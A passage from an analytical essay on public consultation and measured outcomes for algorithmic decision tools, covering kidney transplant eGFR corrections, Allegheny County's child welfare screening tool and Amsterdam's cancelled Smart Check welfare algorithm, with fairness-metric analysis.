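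In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the correction in JAMA Internal Medicine. As HealthDay (2026) reports, it covered 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then slowly declined. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly at first, then declined at the same pace. The study compared trends and did not assign the policy at random, but the correction probably worked, because the rate rose suddenly only among Black candidates.

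A commentary published with the study said the findings suggest that the policy did not harm people of other races. That may be right, since the overall transplant rate rose during the study period, but a small loss would have been hard to detect. There were more than twice as many other candidates as Black candidates, so even if all the extra kidneys for Black candidates had come from them, their rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000. The study estimated that their rate rose by 0.6 per 1,000. Any who did wait longer had previously been ahead partly because of a biased test.

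The correction missed many people. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. Khazanchi told the Inquirer that some hospitals may have had more resources to search old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of the 274 eligible patients at one centre lacked the laboratory results they needed, while 109 received extra time. Other patients had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. The 2014 rules, which require only the date dialysis began, help these patients more.

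## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County, with consultation and measured outcomes

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, consulted professionals and community groups before launching the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, and it has paid for several evaluations since. The tool produces a score that helps officials decide whether to investigate parents for neglecting a child. Parents cannot see this score, whereas kidney patients could read the formula that ranked them and object to it in public.

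The measured results are fairly good. Racial gaps in investigations and in removals of children from their homes narrowed after the county launched its tool, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado found signs that fewer children were injured. But these studies don't test whether consultation made either tool better, and there is little record of what the consultation in Allegheny changed.

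### How the tool scores a family

State law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The county received 11,751 of these discretionary reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Before the county adopted the tool, screeners could look up a family's records in its linked databases, but they found it hard to review them all and had little guidance on how to weigh them.

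For each child in the household, the tool predicts the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses data on the adults as well as the children, including earlier child welfare cases, jail bookings and juvenile probation. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

Under rules introduced with the second version of the tool in November 2018, the county investigates by default if the score is very high (above 17) and a child under 16 is involved. A supervisor can override this default but must give a written reason. Supervisors had often overridden the first version. They investigated only 61% of the reports it marked as "mandatory", and they also investigated 31% of those with low scores. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

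Removal is an awkward proxy for serious harm because the agency helps decide who is removed. The county replies that a judge makes the final decision after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. It also checked the scores against hospital records. Children with the highest score were 21 times as likely as those with the lowest to have a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide (0.65% against 0.03%). The score therefore tracks some real danger, but the comparison doesn't show whether an investigation would prevent it.

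### What the consultation changed

The county held three early meetings about the project with "key external stakeholders and funders", then three open community meetings. It invited more than 30 groups to the community meetings, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which later became one of the tool's main critics. In its account, the county says feedback from these meetings influenced the project throughout, but it doesn't name a change that resulted from them.

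Affected families are hard to find in the records. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined eight documents about the tool and found that the outside stakeholders named in them were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Parents may have attended the open meetings without anyone recording it, in which case nobody can trace what they said to a feature of the tool. When asked about privacy, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held. Pandey and Saxena found no official record of anyone considering the more basic objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger.

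Two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, reviewed the tool's ethics before its launch and approved it. They argued that any screening method will wrongly stigmatise some families, so the county should ask whether the tool does so less than existing practice. The county restricted access to the scores and trained staff about false positives, but it doesn't say whether it would have done this without the review. The reviewers were not complete outsiders, because both worked at universities that the county lists among the winners of the development contract.

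Call screeners influenced the tool more visibly, mostly after its launch. Bruce Noel, who oversees them, said in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that his team had little input into the tool's development. The designers had left the current allegation out of the first version because they thought screeners could assess it themselves. Screeners asked for it to be included, and the county added it to the second version to increase their confidence in the score.

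The county also dropped the original tool's second prediction, whether someone would report the family again, partly because of screeners' feedback. Screeners often felt that families who scored highly on it did not need investigating. Other reasons were that hospital data suggested the prediction was a poor guide to serious harm, and that Black families were already over-represented in reports to the hotline.

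An outside evaluation of the launch also found that only half of the screeners surveyed were confident in the tool's ability to assess risk, and that nearly three-quarters occasionally saw a score that seemed wrong. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites separate research in which screeners had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable.

Families cannot refuse the tool. Screeners must run it before finalising a decision, and it scores every family except those about whom the county holds too little data. Neither parents nor their lawyers may see the score. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents, told the Associated Press that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want to influence the case. The department's director, Erin Dalton, worries that parents who knew their scores might avoid services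 they need. Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, who were testing a similar tool, disagreed and planned to share scores.

### Racial gaps before and after the launch

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the most detailed study of the tool's effects. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool and still work with the county.

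The researchers compared 79,725 discretionary reports made between 2010 and 2019, before and after the screening tool's launch. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving White children, either alone or with children of other races. That gap fell by 3.3 points, or about 31%, after the launch. Among otherwise similar reports with the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points afterward.

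The gap narrowed most among reports with the highest scores, where it fell by six points. Most of these reports trigger the default to investigate, so the default may have mattered more than the information in the score. The overall gap widened somewhat in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring reports appears to have lasted.

The researchers used abuse reports, which the county has to investigate whatever the score, as a comparison to separate the tool's effect on removals from other changes. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.8 points for discretionary reports and 0.1 points for abuse reports. Subtracting the second drop from the first (a "difference-in-differences" design) gives an estimated effect of 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap. This result is significant only at the 10% level, so it is less certain than the result for investigations.

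Errors also became less common for both groups. The table gives each error as a share of all discretionary reports.

| Type of error | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigation, but no child removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigation, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

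The first row shows false negatives, and the other two show different measures of false positives. False negatives fell by 22% for White children but only 11% for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the tool mainly brought more high-risk White children into the investigated group. Such a change can narrow the racial gap even if no Black family avoids an investigation because of the tool.

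Among the highest-risk reports, investigations that did not lead to a removal became more common. These families may have benefited from services, as Rittenhouse and colleagues argue, but the study did not measure the harm an unnecessary investigation does to a family. All three error measures also depend on decisions by courts or the agency, so they would count a mistaken removal as a correct prediction.

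### Why other evaluations found less

Stanford researchers reached more modest conclusions in an earlier evaluation of the first version. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate, while decisions not to investigate became slightly less accurate. The evaluators found no large or consistent racial differences in these changes. The racial gap in opening cases for services narrowed, mainly because the county opened more cases for White children. But the gain in accuracy faded over time for Black children, and individual screeners did not become more consistent.

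The county changed other parts of screening when it introduced the tool. Staff had previously been required to visit the home before deciding on a report about a child under seven, and the new rule required this only for children under four. Screeners also gained a larger role in recommending what to do. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch did not coincide with other changes to screening, but the county's summary describes both changes. Their comparison with abuse reports can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the home-visit rule, because the rule affected only discretionary reports. Some of the improvement they attribute to the tool may therefore have come from the other changes.

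Estimates of the tool's effect on racial gaps also vary widely. In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis in which the developers found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says that the gap in removals fell by 73%, compared with the 48% that Rittenhouse and colleagues eventually published. A second Stanford evaluation, summarised in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, found that the gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but neither result was statistically significant. None of these studies found that the gaps grew, so the tool probably did not make them worse, but the size of any improvement is uncertain.

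### A randomised trial in Colorado

Random assignment avoids the problem of other rules changing at the same time. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Vaithianathan and colleagues had also built this tool, which used the same 1 to 20 scale to predict removal within two years. Teams of about five social workers could see the scores only for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children.

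Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. Because the child welfare agency does not produce hospital records, they are a better measure of harm than removals.

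The social workers did not simply follow the scores. With access to the scores, they investigated no more families overall, and no more high-scoring families, than they did without it. Their meeting notes suggest that having a summary of the family's history let them focus more on the current allegation and on changes at home.

The evidence on race is much weaker because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with such scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the tool. Some of the groups compared contained as few as 23 Black children, so the true effect could be much smaller. The Colorado tool also had no default to investigate, which is the feature of Allegheny's tool that seems to have mattered most for the racial gap there.

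### The critics' case and the county's replies

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit, audited the Allegheny tool in 2023. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* reports that a parent's score could rise because the parent had used county mental health services for a condition such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. HRDAG concluded that the tool could be discriminating against disabled parents. It also objected that some records cast "permanent suspicion" on a family, because parents cannot change their past or challenge its effect on the score.

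The data also come mostly from public services. A parent who sees a private therapist may not appear in the county's databases, while a poorer parent who gets public care for the same condition does. Noel acknowledged that people who have more contact with public systems will get higher scores than middle-class White families. The county and Rittenhouse and colleagues both say the tool excludes race, so HRDAG appears to be mistaken in listing it as an input. The county accepts that other inputs, such as criminal records, are correlated with race.

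The county had answered some of these points before the audit. It said scores are not permanent because the tool recalculates them as the data change, and the state requires old maltreatment reports to be deleted after set periods. A 2018 law may have weakened that protection by letting counties keep records that the state had deleted. The county also found that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. The second version of the tool partly addressed the critics' concerns by dropping benefits data and most mental health and addiction records, but the reason the county gave was that the data had become inconsistent over time, not that using them was unfair.

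Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues made a different criticism in 2022, arguing that staff were correcting a bias in the tool. After the county objected to their data, they repeated the analysis with a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates that following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. But the corrected data reversed their earlier finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, and they no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

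Dalton called this a "hypothetical scenario", and she is right that the county never let the tool decide alone. But the comparison suggests that the results depend on staff being willing to disagree with the score. In 2019 the county was considering a "stronger approach" to make staff agree with the score more often in very high- and low-risk cases. Their disagreement has sometimes been useful. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow them, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

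The corrected data also show a smaller drop in the racial gap in investigations. The gap fell by only 0.7 points after the tool's launch, from 7.8 to 7.1, and the share of Black children investigated barely changed. This is a simple comparison that covers a shorter period and counts children instead of reports, so it doesn't refute the 3.3-point fall that Rittenhouse and colleagues found, but it shows that the result depends partly on how researchers count.

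Some affected parents reject the idea of scoring families at all. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly child welfare workers and parents whom agencies had investigated. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that scoring tools would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Most participants lived in New York or California, and many came through a parents' organisation or the researchers' contacts, so they may not represent families in Allegheny.

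Many participants wanted agencies to use the data for something else, such as evaluating caseworkers and services, advising teachers and doctors when not to report a family, or directing money or childcare to parents before a crisis. One participant who ran a private agency argued that six past cases showed the system had failed to help a family six times, whereas the Allegheny tool uses the same kind of history to predict danger at home. Some participants also warned that offering help through a child welfare agency could expose more families to surveillance.

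The county's general reply is that critics should compare the tool with realistic alternatives. Before 2016 the county had no structured way of assessing risk, and Dalton argues that workers shouldn't have to make about 15,000 decisions a year with very imperfect information. This is a good argument for using the tool over the old screening method, but it isn't a reply to parents who would rather the county spent the money on support for families, because none of the evaluations tested that alternative.

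### Did consultation make the tool better?

The studies in Allegheny and Colorado compare staff using a tool with staff working without one. None of them tests the same tool designed without consultation, so they cannot show what the consultation contributed. The default to investigate is the feature most closely linked to the narrower racial gap. The county says it chose the original threshold to identify as many children at risk of fatal or near-fatal injury as possible, and it does not credit the public with the idea.

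The clearest stakeholder addition to the tool is the current allegation, which the screeners asked for. The tool's accuracy (AUROC) rose from about 0.70 in the first version to 0.76 in the second, but the county also changed the statistical method and much of the data between versions. Researchers could isolate the screeners' contribution by retraining the second version without the allegation and testing both models on the same past reports. They could not run a similar test for affected families, because the county's records don't show anything in the tool that families changed.

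## Welfare checks in Amsterdam, where advisers said stop and the bias reversed

Unlike Allegheny County's records, Amsterdam's show what representatives of the affected people wanted. In March 2022 an advisory council that included benefit recipients told the city to abandon Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city removed some of the variables the council had objected to and carried on. Its own tests then showed that the algorithm wrongly flagged too many foreign nationals. Data scientists corrected this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city cancelled the project that November.

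The council was right to worry about discrimination, but its advice led only to small changes in the algorithm. The city found the bias by testing, and it might have cancelled the project even if nobody had consulted the council.

### How Smart Check chose people to investigate

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit the person's home unannounced. The applicant may also have to wait longer for the money. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases.

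The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

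Smart Check used 15 features of each application, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefit claims. It combined these into a risk score and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model that let staff see how it had reached each score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

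Staff reviewed each flagged application before it could be rejected. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement worker checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision.

The designers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, using staff's judgements of which cases had been "investigation-worthy". The city acknowledged that these judgements were partly subjective. Smart Check therefore learned to predict staff's conclusions about people they had already chosen to investigate, as a proxy for whether an application contains a serious error.

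### The council's advice and the city's response

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, drawn from residents and interest groups, who advised the city on work and income policy. The city consulted the council but did not have to follow its advice. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, explaining the data, the variables and their analysis of bias. Two more meetings followed.

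An account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's objections. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. They considered the use of personal data disproportionate because, by their figures, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

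The team responded mainly to the objection about discrimination, which it could address without giving up the project. It dropped several variables, including age. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it kept using the data. The council stopped engaging with the project after about six months.

Democratic control did not improve much either. Elected city councillors learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told the journalists that the city was informing the council about the system, not asking it to vote.

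The city had also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, the only one of the four that represented benefit recipients, was the only one that objected. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system. He may be right that no version would have satisfied them, since Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had distrusted it from the start. But an objection to the whole project can be reasonable, and choosing better variables would not address it.

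It is unclear whether removing the contested variables made the algorithm fairer. The published accounts do not compare versions with and without them, although the city could do so by retraining the model on the same data. Removing a variable can also leave much of its influence in place, because other variables may be correlated with it. The first model used neither nationality nor gender, yet in tests in May 2022 it was biased by both.

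### Four ways to measure wrongful flags

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses four measures to compare how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own data to protect applicants' privacy.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
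|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that were mistaken. Someone who looked only at that measure could conclude that the model was biased against Dutch people.

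The city decided to equalise the false positive share so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable people. This was a choice about values, and benefit recipients could have had a useful opinion on it, but Lighthouse attributes it to the city alone.

The measures differ partly because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. In the table, wrongly flagged applicants make up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 53% of Dutch applicants did not need investigating, so about 47% did. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 ÷ 43.88) gives about 40% who did not need investigating and 60% who did.

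The city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so these can't be the rates among ordinary applicants. They are closer to the rate in the training data, where staff had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating. Some of the difference between 47% and 60% may also come from how staff labelled people of different nationalities.

With rates like these, the four measures can't all be equal between the two groups unless nobody is wrongly flagged. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who did not need investigating. If both groups had a false positive rate of 30%, the false positive share would be about 16% for Dutch applicants (30% of 53%) and 12% for non-Dutch applicants (30% of 40%).

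The same calculation shows a weakness in the city's chosen measure. If the city had met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 26% chance of being flagged (14 ÷ 53), compared with 35% (14 ÷ 40) for a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong. An applicant might reasonably care more about that difference than about the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged.

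### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Researchers had already studied this conflict in scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that links the error rates for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group that has the property the system is meant to detect, FPR is the false positive rate, FDR is the false discovery rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of real cases that the system misses. Smart Check's first model missed about 56% of the real cases among Dutch applicants, so the formula gives 0.47/0.53 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.44, or about 26%, which matches the table.

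So if two groups have different values of *p* and the same false discovery rate, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the system's flags are never wrong. In the Florida data Chouldechova examined, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. The score was about equally reliable for both groups, but its false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants.

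Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- A given score should mean the same thing in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are real cases whichever group they belong to.
- Real cases should have the same average score in each group.
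- People who are not real cases should also have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal underlying rates. This limit applies to human judgement as well as to algorithms, so it also applied to Amsterdam's caseworkers.

Lighthouse makes the stronger claim that when underlying rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates "will invariably" increase the gap in false discovery rates or in the share flagged. The theorem rules out only exact equality on certain measures at the same time, so it still allows the gaps on several measures to shrink together.

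The next table shows how that could happen. The first pair of columns gives the results for the city's first model. The second pair is an invented example with the same underlying rates. In it, the system flags 235 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants (94 of them wrongly) and 231 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants (81 wrongly).

| Measure | First model, Dutch | First model, non-Dutch | Example, Dutch | Example, non-Dutch |
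|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 35.1% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% | 70% | 75% |

Every gap is smaller in the example, and none is larger than about five percentage points. Shrinking the gaps doesn't require a more accurate algorithm, since the example's flags are slightly less reliable than the first model's. But the example misses many more real cases. The city might also have had to treat applicants differently by nationality to shrink the gaps, which raises legal and moral problems.

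*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that such solutions are common. It used mathematical analysis and five real datasets to show that many models can nearly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of flags, even when underlying rates differ moderately between groups. Doing so was often easier when a system could select only a few people. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) found that adjusting a model's outputs improved three conflicting fairness measures together with little loss of performance.

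These findings are compatible with an approximate version of the theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues also proved. As the gaps on all three of their conditions shrink towards zero, the data must get closer to perfect prediction or equal rates. A city that accepts gaps of a few points may still have many options. People outside the technical team can help decide how large a gap is acceptable and how many missed cases are worth accepting to narrow it.

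### Reweighting the training data

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

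The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city could have wrongly concluded that any bias in the model came from copying the caseworkers.

To correct the model, the data scientists gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to all other cases.

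Suppose 40 of the 100 Western applicants in the training data are worth investigating, as are 60 of the 100 non-Western applicants. Counting each of those 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 Western applicants as about 0.83 gives the Western group a weighted total of 50 cases worth investigating and 50 others. Swapping the two weights gives the non-Western group the same totals. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

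In testing, this brought the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost level, and the model looked considerably fairer than the caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The city did not try to correct other differences, such as the one between men and women.

Reweighting also seems to have made the model less fair to parents. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model already flagged full-time parents more often than others, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap widened after the correction. Changing the weights changes how the model treats every feature, so a correction aimed at nationality can also affect other groups.

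The city did not notice, because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Benefit recipients might have suggested checking this. But officials also had reason to think of it themselves, because an earlier scoring system used in Amsterdam had treated parenthood as a risk factor.

Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the data by migration background would not guarantee fairness to subgroups such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He thought that the city had used every tool advocates of responsible AI recommend, but that the project was a bad idea from the start.

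### Why the bias reversed in the pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The reweighted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had found the same two biases in its caseworkers.

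Part of the model's poor performance probably came from the difference between its training data and real applicants. Suppose a model catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else. If 500 of 1,000 people are real cases, it flags 250 people correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 70 are real cases, it flags 35 correctly and 279 wrongly, so most of its flags are mistakes even though its error rates haven't changed. The pilot's results were not this bad, but Lighthouse concluded that the 0.56 threshold was too low for real applicants.

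Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but not necessarily the bias against Dutch applicants, which is harder to explain. The correction may have been too strong. The designers had chosen weights to offset a difference between groups in the old investigations, and if that difference was smaller among new applicants, the same weights would have reversed the bias.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men. That is 22% more women than men, but a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of applicants, chance would be a less plausible explanation. A longer pilot could have settled this, but it would also have exposed more applicants to a possibly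 biased system. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months.

### Did Smart Check reduce needless investigations?

The city and the journalists disagree about the pilot's results. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method, and the model appeared to perform better. The bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse reports that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

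The two accounts can't both be right if they count the same thing, because more investigations with the same success rate always means more needless ones. Suppose caseworkers would have sent 100 applications to investigators, who would have found problems in 45 and nothing in 55. If Smart Check sent 140 and the success rate stayed the same, investigators would find nothing in 77.

The accounts may rest on different definitions. An enforcement worker checked each flag before a full investigation began, so the city might have counted false positives after that check. It might also have compared the pilot with a different period. Its public summary gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is right.

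It is unclear whether the city could compare the algorithm with the old screening on the same applications during the pilot. Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed each application alongside the algorithm, but Lighthouse says that the algorithm fully replaced the old screening. Lighthouse's account is somewhat more convincing because it is more detailed and comes with published data. However, the data also have problems, because the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

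### What the advisers achieved

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that Smart Check did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024 not to develop it further. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. It had projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

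The account on openresearch.amsterdam says citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the project's development and that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. Hogeschool van Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) also describes the Participation Council's input as valuable. Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop, and the city continued for another 20 months.

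The city probably cancelled Smart Check mainly because of the pilot's results. The team had known since the first tests that the project would end if they could not correct the bias. If the pilot had succeeded, the city might well have kept the system despite the council's objections about privacy and democratic control. De Zwart formally recommended stopping in early November, when officials were already deciding, and that timing may have given his advice more influence. Groot Wassink also said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm, so earlier opposition may have made the decision easier.

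With the power to refuse, the council would have ended Smart Check in March 2022. Nearly 1,600 people would have avoided the pilot, and the city would have saved some money. But it would probably not have learned about its caseworkers' bias, which it measured while developing the model.

Amsterdam has so far done little with that knowledge. It returned to the caseworkers' method after the pilot and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. This is why Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds the cancellation hard to accept. Van der Vliet agrees that the old system discriminates and says the council had always pointed this out.

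Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, burdensome paperwork and the distrust recipients experience, rather than build a better fraud algorithm. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, much as some parents in the child welfare workshops wanted agencies to use data to offer help. The city never tested these ideas against Smart Check, so the pilot can't show which would have helped recipients most.

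Amnesty International wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms and agencies to stop using them now, as van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026).

### Can other people speak for benefit recipients?

A city that doesn't want to consult benefit recipients might ask the general public instead, or rely on staff to imagine what recipients want. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well people who don't claim benefits understand those who do, using three surveys with a total of 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

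In the first survey, 987 Americans considered AI systems that would decide welfare claims one to six weeks faster than public servants but wrongly reject 5% to 30% more of them. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some claimants and non-claimants answered for themselves, and others tried to answer as a member of the other group would. Claimants were 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points.

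Respondents to the British survey could earn a small payment for each accurate guess, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits in the past, or being told that claimants could appeal to a human made no clear difference. In the third survey, Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, and claimants cared roughly half as much about speed as non-claimants did.

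These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and the surveys measured willingness to let AI decide, which is not quite the same as trust in AI. The surveys also covered decisions to grant or refuse benefits, whereas Smart Check only chose applications to investigate. Even so, the differences are a good reason to ask claimants directly, especially since claimants are usually a minority whose views would have little effect on a public average.

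The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a press release about the study, uses Smart Check to illustrate the danger but gets some of the history wrong. It says the city suspended the programme in 2025, but the pilot had ended well over a year earlier. It also says the system disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, without explaining that the biases against immigrants and women appeared in different versions.

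Amsterdam had a Participation Council that could tell the city what recipients thought. On 12 December 2023, a few weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the project, the city's executive proposed withdrawing the ordinance that had established the council, and the city council did so, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The timing alone doesn't show that the two decisions were connected. Rules in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2025), the Dutch government's official publications, describe an advisory council that appears to be the Participation Council's successor. Former members of either council cannot join, which seems to be a limit on repeat terms.

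## Chatbot rules written with public input

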